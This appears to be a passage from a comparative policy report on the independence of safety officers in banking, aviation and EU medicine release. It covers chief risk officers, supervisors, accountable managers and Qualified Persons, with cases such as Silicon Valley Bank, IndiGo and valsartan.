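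The bank bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a CRO, so the later vacancy does not explain those purchases. The Federal Reserve's review, which Michael Barr led and published in April 2023, found that the bank had breached its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. The measured risk fell although the bonds had not changed, so the problem was solved only on paper, as it was when Lehman raised its limit. A good CRO might have blocked the change, but the post was vacant. British rules, as introduced in 2016, let an unapproved stand-in cover an unexpected absence for only 12 weeks.

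### What government supervisors add

Because a chief executive cannot dismiss bank supervisors, they can make up for some of a CRO's weaknesses. They can enter the bank, read its internal papers and question its staff, and at the largest American banks examiners work on the premises all year. Much of this supervision happens in private, and an examiner may see a risk report in the same week as the CRO and ask the directors what they plan to do about it.

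American examiners commonly raise a problem through a matter requiring attention, a formal criticism that goes to the board and that the bank must act on. The Federal Register (2026) sets out the agencies' stronger tools for unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies can order the bank to stop, issue a temporary order when the danger is urgent, fine the bank for each day the practice continues, or end its deposit insurance, without which few banks could survive. An order to stop a certain kind of lending is stop power in the full sense, which no CRO has under the rules described above.

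These powers help only if supervisors use them in time. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, published its account of Credit Suisse in December 2023, after rival UBS had taken over the bank in an emergency. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. Since 2012 it had completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank, but only three against individuals. FINMA could bar people from senior jobs in banking but seldom did. It could not impose fines, and afterwards it asked for that power and for a senior managers regime.

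The Federal Reserve was similarly slow with Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors started work on a stronger agreement with the bank in August 2022 but had not finished it when depositors withdrew their money. In both cases, supervisors had identified many of the weaknesses, and the bank had learned that it could operate for years with a long list of criticisms.

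### The narrower American standards of 2026

That record could support two opposite responses from supervisors, either acting sooner and more forcefully on weak governance or issuing fewer criticisms and concentrating on problems that might cause a bank to fail. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, chose the second approach in a joint rule that took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not take part but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

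The rule defines an unsafe or unsound practice for the first time. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, be likely to harm them materially or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The test for a matter requiring attention is somewhat easier to meet. It requires either harm that examiners could reasonably expect under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or a violation of banking law.

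Anything less becomes a supervisory observation. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that observations create no requirement and no expectation that anyone will present them to the board. Management decides whether to act on them.

In *Statement of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), the head of the OCC told Congress in June that Washington had too often tried to eliminate risk after 2008 instead of managing it. He argued that this discouraged prudent lending and pushed financial activity into less regulated parts of the economy. He wants supervision to rest on examiners' judgement rather than on "arbitrary checklists". The two agencies add that the bank failures of March 2023 show why examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. This argument has some merit, because a board that receives 31 findings may well give the one about interest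 rates no more attention than the other 30.

The agencies received 36 comments on their draft, and several opponents argued that waiting until harm is likely means waiting until it is too late. Others pointed out that the test could miss dangers that are improbable but very large. For example, a practice with a 10% chance of ruining a bank each year probably won't ruin it this year, but has a 65% chance of doing so within ten years. Whether an examiner would call that likely depends on the period considered, and the agencies declined to set one. They also declined to define "likely" as a percentage, arguing that nobody can measure the probability of future events that precisely.

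Critics also warned that banks might now put their financial results ahead of their controls, and that poor policies and procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience. They maintain that the new test would have been enough at Silicon Valley Bank, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022 and examiners could have criticised the bank's exposure to it. That is true of the bank's bonds, but it is much less clear that examiners could have formally criticised the bank for lacking a CRO, since an empty post does not by itself damage a bank's finances.

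This matters for CROs because most of their safeguards concern process, such as who approves a dismissal or who attends a meeting. The OCC's heightened standards are guidelines, and the agencies state in the Federal Register that failing to follow guidelines does not count as breaking a banking law. So if a national bank lets its chief executive dismiss the CRO without asking the board, examiners apparently cannot issue a matter requiring attention unless they show that material financial harm could reasonably be expected to follow. The OCC can use a separate legal procedure to demand a plan from a bank that falls short of its guidelines, but it is not required to.

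The agencies' draft would have applied the new definition to individuals as well as banks. A few commenters objected that this would impede cases against people at large banks, even when their actions caused a sizeable loss. The agencies accepted that one person's misconduct might not materially harm a large bank as a whole, so that person could escape any penalty there, move to a smaller bank and do the same again. The final rule therefore leaves cases against individuals under the earlier standards.

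Sanneh (2026) reports in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the rule change gives banks more of the responsibility for managing downside risk. Much of that work falls to the CRO, who now has less support from examiners on nonmaterial risks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from artificial intelligence.

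In December 2025 the OCC also proposed raising the asset threshold for the heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. KPMG expects this would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8 (*OCC Heightened Standards*, 2026). The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that it considers highly complex or unusually risky. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that most large institutions could then use whatever risk framework suits them best (*OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, 2026).

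The proposal may save money and change little for a bank with a simple business and a good board. But CROs at about 30 banks would lose the OCC's requirement that the board approve their dismissal. Regulation YY, which would still apply to many of the parent companies, has no such requirement. As of 1 September 2026, the OCC's list of recent rules did not include a final version (OCC, 2026).

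## Accountable managers and safety management systems in aviation

Bank regulators try to keep the chief risk officer separate from the executives who run the bank's profit-making businesses. Aviation regulators do nearly the opposite, requiring an airline to name one senior executive who controls its budget and answers for its safety. A safety officer can recommend hiring fifty more pilots, but only someone who controls the budget can approve it. Because that executive also answers for safety, they cannot claim it was another department's job.

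European rules call this executive the accountable manager, while international standards and American rules use "accountable executive". This person heads line management and can ground aircraft, pay for repairs or cut the schedule without asking a safety committee. A captain can refuse to take off, but the rules give nobody inside the airline a similar veto over its budget or timetable.

### What the post requires

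An airline in the European Union must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that it can finance all its activities and carry them out to the required standard. This wording appears in *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rulebook for aircraft operators. A company applying for an operating certificate must give the national authority the manager's name, position, qualifications and experience, and explain how the money will be available. The accountable manager need not be the chief executive, but if it is someone else, the national authority should make sure that person has direct access to the chief executive and a large enough budget for air operations.

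The authority assesses an airline's first accountable manager when it decides whether to certify the airline, and the airline needs prior approval to replace that manager later. According to EASA guidance, a change of safety manager normally doesn't need approval, though the airline must still notify the authority. The regulator can therefore block the appointment of the person who controls the budget, but usually not the person with the safety expertise.

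The American rules are more explicit about money. Under Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Safety Management Systems* (2025), the accountable executive must control the financial and human resources the operations require and have final authority over those operations. The FAA can ask for evidence that the company's safety system meets the rules, but Part 5 does not require the agency to approve the executive.

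Both sets of rules broadly follow the standards in Annex 19 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations civil aviation agency. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the current text, which became applicable on 26 November 2026. This text distinguishes accountability, an obligation that nobody may delegate, from responsibilities, tasks that people may hand to others. An accountable executive can therefore appoint someone to run the safety system but still has to answer for how well it works.

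| | EU accountable manager | ICAO accountable executive | US accountable executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must control | Enough authority to finance and carry out all activities properly | Annex 19 leaves this to each country | Money, staff and final decisions on operations |
| Answers for | An effective management system, including safety | An effective safety management system | The safety management system and the safety of operations |
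| May delegate | Compliance work, to managers who answer to the accountable manager | Tasks, but not accountability | Tasks, but not ultimate responsibility |
| Regulator's check on the person | Review before certification, approval of later changes | Annex 19 leaves this to each country | None in Part 5 |

A small change of wording in ICAO's *Annex 19* shows that ICAO wants the accountable executive, rather than the safety manager, to be blamed for a bad system. The first edition (2013) made the safety manager responsible for maintaining an "effective" system, but omitted that word from the executive's duty to maintain one. The current text includes "effective" in the executive's duty and drops it from the safety manager's.

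### The safety management system

No executive can personally check several hundred flights a day, so the accountable manager depends on the airline's safety management system (SMS) to find hazards and report the important ones to people who can deal with them.

The FAA gives an example in the preamble to its 2024 rule, *Safety Management Systems*. A factory technician assembles part of an aircraft with a tool that he doesn't know is miscalibrated. Months later, an airline's pilots notice repeated problems with the flight controls. The problems are so minor that the pilots might not mention them without a reporting system, but with one they tell their managers, who notify the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the fault to the tool, corrects the calibration process, identifies the other aircraft assembled with the tool and sends their operators maintenance instructions.

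The first step depends on people being willing to report. Part 5 requires a confidential system through which employees can report hazards and suggest solutions "without concern of reprisal". The company must also define what behaviour it will punish, so employees know the limits of this protection. When it finds a hazard that another organisation could deal with, it must tell that organisation, as the airline does in the example.

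The next step is risk assessment, where Part 5 treats risk as a combination of the severity and likelihood of a hazard's potential effect. The company analyses the hazard, compares the risk with the level it considers acceptable and designs a control if the risk is too high. Before introducing the control, it must evaluate whether the remaining risk will be acceptable. It must follow these steps for new or revised systems, new operating procedures and hazards found in service.

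An airline defines its own process for deciding which risks are acceptable and names the levels of management that may accept them. This gives it some of the freedom that Lehman Brothers had with its risk limits. The airline must still obey every specific regulation on maintenance, training and pilots' hours, which limits how far it can lower its own standards, so the freedom matters most where no specific rule applies.

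Safety assurance means checking whether the controls work. The company monitors and audits its operations, investigates incidents and reviews its performance against its own safety objectives. The accountable executive must take part in these reviews and order corrective action when performance falls short. The company trains everyone with a role in the system, including the accountable executive, and must keep each person's training records for as long as it employs that person.

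### Who brings the accountable manager bad news

Accountable managers cannot be expected to pay to fix hazards they never hear about. European rules create two posts to keep the accountable manager informed of hazards, and they protect one post better than the other.

The compliance monitoring manager checks whether the airline follows the rules. EASA's guidance gives this person direct access to the accountable manager and to all parts of the airline. The compliance monitoring manager may not also be one of the nominated managers who run areas such as flight operations or crew training, and auditors may not audit work they are responsible for. Britain kept much of the European framework after leaving the EU, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system* requires the airline to report compliance findings to the accountable manager.

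The safety manager runs the SMS, which includes helping managers to find hazards, checking that they complete safety actions, and giving advice. In larger airlines, the accountable manager chairs a safety review board of department heads. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, the safety manager "may attend" this board "as appropriate" and may give the accountable manager any information needed for decisions. These powers are purely advisory and do not guarantee the safety manager a seat at the meeting where department heads discuss money.

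ICAO allows a safety manager to hold other duties as long as these create no conflict of interest. EASA says its guidance does not prevent the safety manager of a large operator from also being a nominated manager, and it leaves the national authority to judge whether the combination suits the airline. So a head of flight operations could in principle run the system that assesses the risks of flight operations. One person may also be both safety manager and compliance monitoring manager, if the accountable manager gives both jobs enough resources.

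Before the current rules, airlines had informal arrangements for conversations between the safety department and the accountable manager. For *Guidance on Organisational Structures*, Clark, Gray and Sorensen (2009) sent a questionnaire to European airlines through their trade associations and received nine replies. Seven safety departments reported directly to the accountable manager, but only two airlines mentioned formal meetings, held monthly at one and every three months at the other. At the rest, the safety department and the accountable manager appeared to rely on running into each other during work. None of the nine appeared to have a fully working programme for managing risk.

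Clark and colleagues warned that nine replies cannot represent an industry, and the airlines ranged from a national flag carrier to a charter firm with one aircraft. The survey also predates the current European rules. Still, it points to a weakness that an organisation chart would not show, since the chart would have had all seven of those departments reporting directly to the top. Informal contact can work well when the safety manager and the accountable manager get on, but it is less reliable when the safety manager has an expensive problem to report and the accountable manager is busy.

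ICAO's manual at the time may have contributed. Clark and colleagues reported that its second edition called for safety information to go through committees and described direct contact with the accountable executive as a "backdoor" to be used rarely. They recommended formal communication and an independent safety support function that acts with the accountable executive's full authority.

### The 2024 rule for manufacturers

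A 2015 rule required American airlines to introduce a safety management system (SMS), and all of them had one by 2018, but aircraft manufacturers did not have to introduce one. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an international panel recommended that the FAA encourage manufacturers to have a system safety function, such as an SMS, that was independent of their design organisation. In December 2020 Congress made an SMS compulsory for companies that hold both a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, and a production certificate for the same product.

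The FAA's rule, published on 26 April 2024, covers these companies, including Boeing, as well as companies that build under a licensed design or license their designs to others. It also covers charter, commuter and air tour operators. Firms that make only parts are not covered but may join a voluntary programme described in the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024).

| Date | Step for existing manufacturers |
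|---|---|
| 27 December 2020 | Congress orders the FAA to write a rule |
| 28 May 2024 | The rule takes effect |
| 28 November 2024 | Deadline for sending the FAA an implementation plan for approval |
| 28 May 2027 | Deadline for having the SMS in operation |

Congress wanted manufacturers to adopt their systems within four years of the 2020 law, but the final deadline is almost two and a half years later than that. A company that applies for a production certificate after the rule took effect has 36 months from submitting its plan.

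Two of the requirements go beyond a standard SMS. The manufacturer must adopt a code of ethics for all staff, including executives, that makes safety the highest priority. Holders of both certificates must also send the FAA a summary of their confidential employee reports every six months. The reporting duty is more useful because it may alert the regulator to a problem that the accountable executive has chosen to tolerate. But the company writes the summary, which may be too vague to reveal such problems.

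Part 5 does not require the independence that the international panel recommended. The accountable executive must designate enough managers to run the SMS, and they report to that executive, but they need not be separate from the designers whose work they assess. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, welcomed the rule but wanted further action to protect all passengers. It did not object to the accountable executive's role (NTSB, 2024).

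### Does an SMS make flying safer?

The FAA's case for the 2024 rule relies more on reasoning than on measurement. The agency estimated the cost at $47.4 million a year, excluding what companies would spend on fixing the hazards they found, and described the benefits without quantifying them. It called its evidence from companies already in the voluntary programme anecdotal. One participant reported that managers now took formal action on low-risk problems within 90 days and on high-risk ones within hours. Another reported a substantial drop in its main categories of risk.

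Charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents between 2015 and 2019, and the FAA identified 35 with deaths or serious injuries that an SMS could have mitigated. It identified four such accidents out of 33 among air tour operators. These judgements were made with hindsight and assume that the SMS works. An analyst who knows that a pilot flew into bad weather can easily imagine a risk assessment that would have prevented the flight.

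Some commenters doubted that the benefits would reach small firms. One pointed out that the FAA had offered no statistical evidence for imposing an SMS on businesses with a single pilot. The FAA kept such firms within the rule but excused them from several requirements, including a confidential system for reporting hazards, which would have had only one user.

In 2012 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published a somewhat more encouraging systematic review, by Matthew Thomas, of research on safety management systems in several industries. He found few good studies, but they gave some support to the view that organisations with a certified system have fewer accidents. Their results differed on which parts of the system mattered most. Companies that adopt a good SMS may also have been more careful to begin with, which makes the effect of the system hard to measure, as it does for a bank's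 chief risk officer.

The accident rate alone will not answer the question. Commercial flying became much safer over several decades in which aircraft, navigation and training also improved, and fatal airline accidents are now so rare that one crash can change a year's figures. The strongest evidence would probably come from intermediate results, such as how long a reported hazard goes unresolved. Under the new Annex 19, countries must periodically assess companies' systems, according to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026). These assessments could produce such data if regulators record more than whether the manuals exist.

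### Air India and IndiGo

On 20 June 2025, India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), sent Air India's accountable manager a notice demanding an explanation for two flights from Bengaluru to London in May. Both had exceeded the ten-hour limit on pilots' flight time. The notice came eight days after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad and killed 260 people, but it did not concern that accident.

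Air India answered that it had interpreted a temporary permission differently from the regulator, the DGCA. The permission was meant to help airlines cope with the closure of airspace near the border with Pakistan. In August the DGCA found the reply unsatisfactory and issued a warning, but the accountable manager kept the post.

The DGCA treated three less senior officials, including a divisional vice-president, more harshly. On the same day as the notice, it ordered Air India to remove them from all work on crew scheduling. Pilots had flown without meeting requirements on licensing, rest and recent experience. Air India had found these breaches in an internal review and disclosed them voluntarily. The regulator had reason to act because the breaches were serious and repeated, but its order may make schedulers less willing to report breaches they find.

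The second, much larger case involved IndiGo, India's biggest airline. India had announced stricter limits on pilots' duty hours in January 2024, and the last of them took effect on 1 November 2025. IndiGo did not have enough pilots to fly its winter schedule under the new limits. Between 3 and 5 December it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, disrupting travel for more than 300,000 passengers. On 6 December the DGCA sent notices to IndiGo's chief executive and to its accountable manager, who was the chief operating officer, and gave them 24 hours to respond.

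The regulator announced the outcome of its inquiry in January 2026. It blamed poor preparation and an excessive focus on getting the most out of crews and aircraft, which had left little slack in the rosters.

| Who | Consequence |
|---|---|
| IndiGo | Fine of 222 million rupees, about $2.4 million |
| Chief executive | Caution |
| Chief operating officer, as accountable manager | Warning |
| Senior vice-president for operations control | Warning, and removal from the job |

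The DGCA also dismissed four of its own inspectors who had overseen IndiGo. The fine was roughly equal to the airline's average daily profit in the previous financial year.

An IndiGo executive's failure to pay for enough pilots also led the regulator to waive safety rules, which no penalty reversed. With passengers stranded across the country, the DGCA temporarily exempted the airline from some of the new limits on night flying, which were meant to prevent fatigue. A small airline in the same position might have had to stop flying.

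In a similar case in November 2026, the DGCA fined IndiGo employees, including some in regulated management posts, a total of 375,000 rupees (about $4,000) over lapses found in a maintenance audit that July. It warned others and moved to suspend or withdraw some authorisations, according to Akila News' *જાળવણીમાં ખામી બદલ DGCA ની લાલ આંખ* (2026), a report in Gujarati.

### Incentives, paperwork and scapegoats

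The argument for concentrated accountability is that the person who pays for safety should also take the blame when it is lacking. At NASA, safety staff knew about problems but depended on the shuttle programme for money. An accountable manager, by contrast, can approve an extra inspection the same day. The regulator also knows whom to summon, and the executive cannot blame a safety department for not objecting strongly enough. Britain's Senior Managers Regime applies much the same reasoning to banks.

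Making one manager accountable should work best for failures that show up quickly, such as breaches of duty limits, which a regulator can find in the rosters within weeks. It should work less well for failures that may take years to appear. Suppose an airline cuts a maintenance team, which saves money every year but adds a 0.5% annual chance of a serious accident. An accountable manager who stays for four years has a 98% chance of leaving before that accident happens, but if the airline keeps the smaller team for twenty years, it has nearly a 10% chance of suffering it. The savings raise the manager's bonus each year, while a successor will probably have to explain the accident.

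Even then, the threat has to be credible. A warning causes an executive some embarrassment, whereas the extra pilots IndiGo needed would have cost a substantial amount every month. If regulators rarely go beyond warnings, accountable managers will reasonably give more weight to their profit targets.

Stronger penalties could encourage defensive paperwork, as they may among risk officers at British banks. A European accountable manager signs a statement that the airline will continuously comply with the rules, and the airline's SMS produces policies, risk assessments, minutes and training records. Investigators need these documents, and writing a risk assessment can force people to think, but a complete file can still contain wrong assessments. An SMS is supposed to assess changes such as new duty limits in advance. IndiGo had almost two years' notice of its new limits, yet the regulator warned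 its chief operating officer for failing to assess them properly.

Critics also worry that the accountable manager will become a scapegoat for problems the board and shareholders created over many years. The Indian cases suggest that subordinates may take the blame instead. In both, the accountable manager received a warning while people lower down lost their jobs. The rules forbid delegating accountability, but in practice it had passed to the managers who drew up rosters and ran the control centre, and they could not have hired the missing pilots.

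## The Qualified Person who releases medicines in Europe

In the European Union, a drug company cannot sell a batch of medicine until a named professional, the Qualified Person (QP), has certified it. No other individual in the seven cases has a stronger power over release. Management has no procedure for overriding a QP's objection, whereas NASA's administrator could launch Discovery despite his safety chief's no vote. A QP may have no budget, however, while an airline's accountable manager can spend money to improve safety.

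The role dates from 1975 and exists only in the EU and a few associated European countries, according to the *QP Code of Practice* (2018), a guide to professional conduct for British QPs. American rules give the power to reject a batch to the company's quality control unit, a department rather than a named person.

The legal basis for the role is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), which each member state implements through its own legislation. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice, gives the practical detail.

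### From the factory to the pharmacy

A company that wants to make a batch of 500,000 blood pressure tablets for sale needs two licences first. The marketing authorisation approves the medicine, including how the company makes it and the specification that every batch must meet. The specification covers, for example, how much active ingredient a tablet contains, how fast it dissolves and how much of each known impurity is acceptable. The manufacturing authorisation covers the factory, and to get it the company must show that it has a Qualified Person (QP).

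The active ingredient comes from a chemical plant outside Europe. The tablet maker must audit that plant, or pay someone else to do it, and check that the ingredient is genuine. A factory in Spain then mixes the ingredients and presses the tablets, while its staff record each step. A second factory, in Ireland, packs them.

Every manufacturing site in the EU needs at least one QP. The Spanish QP signs a confirmation that his factory did its share of the work properly. The Irish QP, who will certify the finished batch, can rely on that confirmation. The two must agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who assesses the effect of anything that goes wrong.

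A laboratory tests samples from the batch against the specification. If a factory outside the EU had made the finished tablets, an EU laboratory would have to carry out a full analysis, unless the EU had agreed to accept the exporting country's controls.

The QP certifies how the company made the batch as well as how the samples performed, because testing a tablet or a vial usually destroys it, so the laboratory can check only a few. If one in every hundred vials of an injectable medicine is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20 of them, there is an 82% chance that all 20 will be clean.

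Until then, the batch stays in quarantine. Staff label it and store it separately, or a computer system blocks anyone from shipping it. The company may send it to another approved site, but it must stay in quarantine there too.

The Irish QP reviews the production records, the test results, and any investigations or complaints relevant to the batch. If she is satisfied, she signs a certificate and enters the batch in a register, which inspectors must be able to consult for at least five years. She then formally notifies the warehouse, and staff move the tablets into saleable stock. If the tablets turn out to be defective, investigators can look up who certified them.

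### Who can be a QP

Article 48 of the directive requires a manufacturer to have at least one QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. If its only QP resigns, nobody can certify its products until it has a replacement.

Article 49 normally requires a QP to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, from organic chemistry to toxicology. The QP also needs at least two years of practical experience analysing medicines and checking their quality at licensed manufacturers. A longer degree reduces this to one year or six months.

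These conditions protect her independence as well as the quality of her work. A chief executive who dislikes her decisions cannot replace her with someone loyal but unqualified. The few people who could replace her have similar training and would take the same professional risks by signing. She can probably also find another job more easily than an employee whose skills are useful to only one company.

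Article 51 makes the QP responsible for ensuring that the company has made and checked each batch in line with the law and the marketing authorisation. This responsibility is "without prejudice to" her relationship with the company, which means that she answers for the batch whatever her employer wants but remains an employee who takes instructions on other matters.

Article 52 requires member states to enforce QPs' duties, either through administrative measures or by subjecting QPs to a professional code of conduct. Member states may also allow the authorities to suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin for failing in those duties. Because this is optional, a QP can face suspension at that stage in one country but not in another.

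The company has duties towards the QP too. Under Article 46 it must enable her to do her job, for example by providing the necessary facilities. It must also inform the authority immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly. An inspector who receives such a notice can ask why she left and which batches she had refused to certify. But the directive does not require the company to give a reason, and the authority has no right to approve or block her dismissal. The chief risk officer of a large bank in the EU is better protected from dismissal, because the bank needs its supervisory board's consent to remove her.

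### What the QP must check herself

The European Commission lists only three things that a QP must personally ensure before she certifies a batch:

- The company's manufacturing licence permits the certification.
- The company has met any extra requirements in national law.
- Somebody has recorded the certification in the register.

The Qualified Person is also responsible for a further 21 points, but trained staff or outside contractors may do the work. These are the points that determine whether the medicine is any good, such as whether suppliers' ingredients meet the specification, whether test results are acceptable, and whether investigators have looked far enough into any problem with the batch.

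No one person could do all this for every batch. A QP who certifies ten batches in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each, and the production records alone may run to hundreds of pages. So she relies on the company's quality system, the procedures by which it trains staff, approves suppliers, tests products and investigates faults. Under Annex 16 she may do this, but she should have continuing assurance that the system is reliable. If she relies on an outside auditor's report about an ingredient supplier, she should make sure that somebody has assessed and approved the report in writing. She should also know the result of any audit that could be critical to a product's quality before she certifies a batch.

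Like the review committees at Davis-Besse, the QP depends on the papers that staff send her. If a technician invents a temperature reading, she will probably certify the batch. She has two advantages over a committee that meets twice a year. She sees every batch, and she can withhold her signature until somebody answers her question, which gives colleagues a reason to answer quickly. Under the *QP Code of Practice*, she should also spend enough time at the factory to do her job properly, and warn senior management if the site has too few QPs.

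### When production does not go to plan

Suppose a dryer at the Spanish factory ran for twenty minutes at seven degrees above the temperature specified in the marketing authorisation. The QP may still certify the batch, but only if the ingredients, packaging and finished tablets all meet their registered specifications. The company must also investigate thoroughly, correct the cause, and conclude from a risk assessment that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. As part of that assessment, it should consider whether to add the batch to the programme that tests how well tablets keep in storage.

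If the tablets dissolve too slowly and fail the specification, the QP cannot certify them under this procedure, no matter how small she thinks the risk is or how badly hospitals need them.

The procedure covers only unexpected deviations. If the factory wants to keep the dryer at the higher temperature, the company may have to apply for a variation, a change to the marketing authorisation. A drug company has to ask the regulator to change its specification, whereas the shuttle programme could grant itself waivers before the Columbia accident and Lehman Brothers could raise its own risk limits. This is a large part of why the QP's power is so strong. A manager who wants to sell a failed batch gains little by persuading the QP that the limit is too strict, because the QP cannot change it.

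The word "negligible" is the weak point, because whether a hot dryer had a negligible effect is a matter of judgement. The colleagues who supply the evidence may also work for the department that ran the dryer. A manager who wants to influence the QP will probably concentrate on cases like this, where the QP could reasonably decide either way.

### An employee with a veto

Articles 40 to 53 of the directive, which cover manufacturing and the QP, contain few of the independence safeguards that bank and nuclear regulators use.

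| Safeguard | What the QP has |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The company chooses, among people with the legal qualifications |
| Dismissal | The company decides, and must inform the authority |
| Reporting line | No rule in the directive |
| Pay | No rule in the directive |
| Resources | The company must provide what she needs for her duties |
| Access to information | Annex 16 expects the company to give her supply chain records and audit reports |
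| Legal protection | The company must keep the post filled, but these articles do not forbid punishing a refusal |
| Report to an outsider | No duty to report a refusal or a dispute |

The boss of a Qualified Person (QP) may be the factory manager whose output she is delaying, and her bonus may depend on that output. The *QP Code of Practice* says QPs are typically part of a site's quality department and that the lead QP would "ideally" belong to the senior management team. A 2019 EU law protects employees who report breaches of rules on medicines. But a QP who just declines to sign off a batch may not have reported anything, so it is unclear how far the law would protect her.

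The directive even lets the holder of a manufacturing licence act as the company's QP if he has the qualifications, so the owner of a small firm could certify batches that he profits from selling. This is presumably a concession to businesses too small to employ a second expert, but it removes the separation between safety authority and line management altogether.

Small firms often hire a QP on contract instead. A contractor with six clients loses only part of her income if one leaves, which may make her bolder than an employee. But she spends less time at each factory, and a client who finds her too strict can decline to renew her contract. The British code requires her to make sure the company will give her free access to people, documents and premises, and recommends that she contact her professional body or the regulator's inspector if she and the company disagree about her duties.

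Larger companies have several QPs, so a manager whose first QP refuses can ask another. Under the code, QPs who disagree should talk to each other and take any significant difference they cannot settle to senior management. This is an odd arrangement, since senior management wants to sell the batch. But the second QP does not have to sign. He should take account of any deviation that could affect compliance, and if he certifies the batch, he becomes the one responsible for it.

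QPs lack these safeguards, but they belong to a profession. In Britain, their professional bodies can investigate them and strike them off the register. Under the code, a QP who certifies a batch without ensuring that the relevant tests and checks have been done has a case of professional misconduct to answer, before both her professional body and the medicines regulator, the MHRA. The MHRA can also remove her name from a manufacturer's licence. Under the code, QPs have duties to the MHRA as well as to their employer, a double role they share with the Boeing employees who certify aircraft.

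The threat of discipline gives the QP the opposite incentive to an offshore worker who fears blame for a false alarm. A batch can't be released until she signs for it, and she risks her career if she signs when she shouldn't, but only her employer's displeasure if she refuses without good reason. This should make her cautious, and she can tell a manager who presses her to sign that she could lose her licence to practise. However, a nervous QP may hold back good medicine, which can harm patients when supplies are short.

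The threat of discipline deters a QP least when a bad decision is unlikely to be discovered. If she certifies contaminated eye drops, patients may be in hospital within a week. But if she accepts a weak explanation for why a dryer ran too hot, the tablets may lose a little strength near the end of their shelf life, and nobody may ever trace this to her decision.

British QPs under pressure can also get advice. If an employer pushes a QP to depart from her obligations and quoting the rules does not help, she may consult her professional body in confidence, preferably after telling the employer. Each body can put her in touch with an experienced QP, which is useful because a QP at a small company may have no colleague who understands her position. But she must decide for herself whether to involve an outsider.

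### A hazard that nobody had specified

In July 2018 European authorities began recalling blood pressure medicines that contained valsartan made by Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese chemical company. The valsartan contained NDMA, a nitrosamine that probably causes cancer in people.

The contamination probably began when Huahai changed its manufacturing process in 2012. The new process used a solvent that can break down into dimethylamine. It also used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent, and under the right conditions nitrite and dimethylamine react to form NDMA. Neither manufacturers nor regulators had expected nitrosamines in this type of medicine, so specifications set no limit for them and routine tests did not cover them.

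For about six years, QPs across Europe could correctly certify that contaminated tablets met their specification. The European Medicines Agency estimated in 2019 that NDMA could cause 22 extra cancers among 100,000 patients who took the highest dose of Huahai's valsartan every day for six years. Those patients would develop tens of thousands of cancers anyway, so doctors had almost no chance of noticing the extra ones.

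A very inquisitive QP might have done better. Annex 16, which came into operation in 2016, makes her responsible for ensuring that somebody has evaluated any change to how the company makes or tests a product. She could have asked what by-products the new process might create. But she was one or two companies removed from the chemistry, and the specialists who reviewed the process had missed the problem. Refusing to sign because of a hunch would also have put her in a weak position. Nobody can force a QP to certify a batch, and under the *QP Code of Practice* she should consider patient safety beyond her strict legal duty. Still, a QP who rejects tablets that pass every test will need a reason that her employer and her professional body can understand.

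The QP system became useful again once regulators knew about nitrosamines, required companies to review their medicines for the risk, and set limits for the impurities. Where a limit was added to a medicine's specification, a QP could hold back any batch that exceeded it. A release power is therefore a good way to apply existing knowledge of a hazard to every batch, but a poor way to discover a new one. It also needs an agreed specification to check against, which a release signature for AI models would lack at first.

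### What the EU reform changes

The European Parliament approved a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. The new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of the reform applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a network for research on children's medicines. The new directive repeals the 2001 directive (InfoEUROPA, *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano*, 2026).

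The reform keeps the QP. In February, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a compromise text that repeats the main rules almost word for word, including the phrase "without prejudice to", but moves the detailed qualifications to an annex. The final law may differ in detail. A trade commentary, *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, complains that the annex does "not bring a real relief", which suggests that some companies had hoped for easier conditions.

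Several smaller changes in the February text would strengthen the role:

| Subject | 2001 directive | February 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Location | No explicit rule | At least one QP must live and work in the EU |
| Experience | Two years in analysis and quality checks, with reductions for longer degrees | Must also suit the types of product she certifies |
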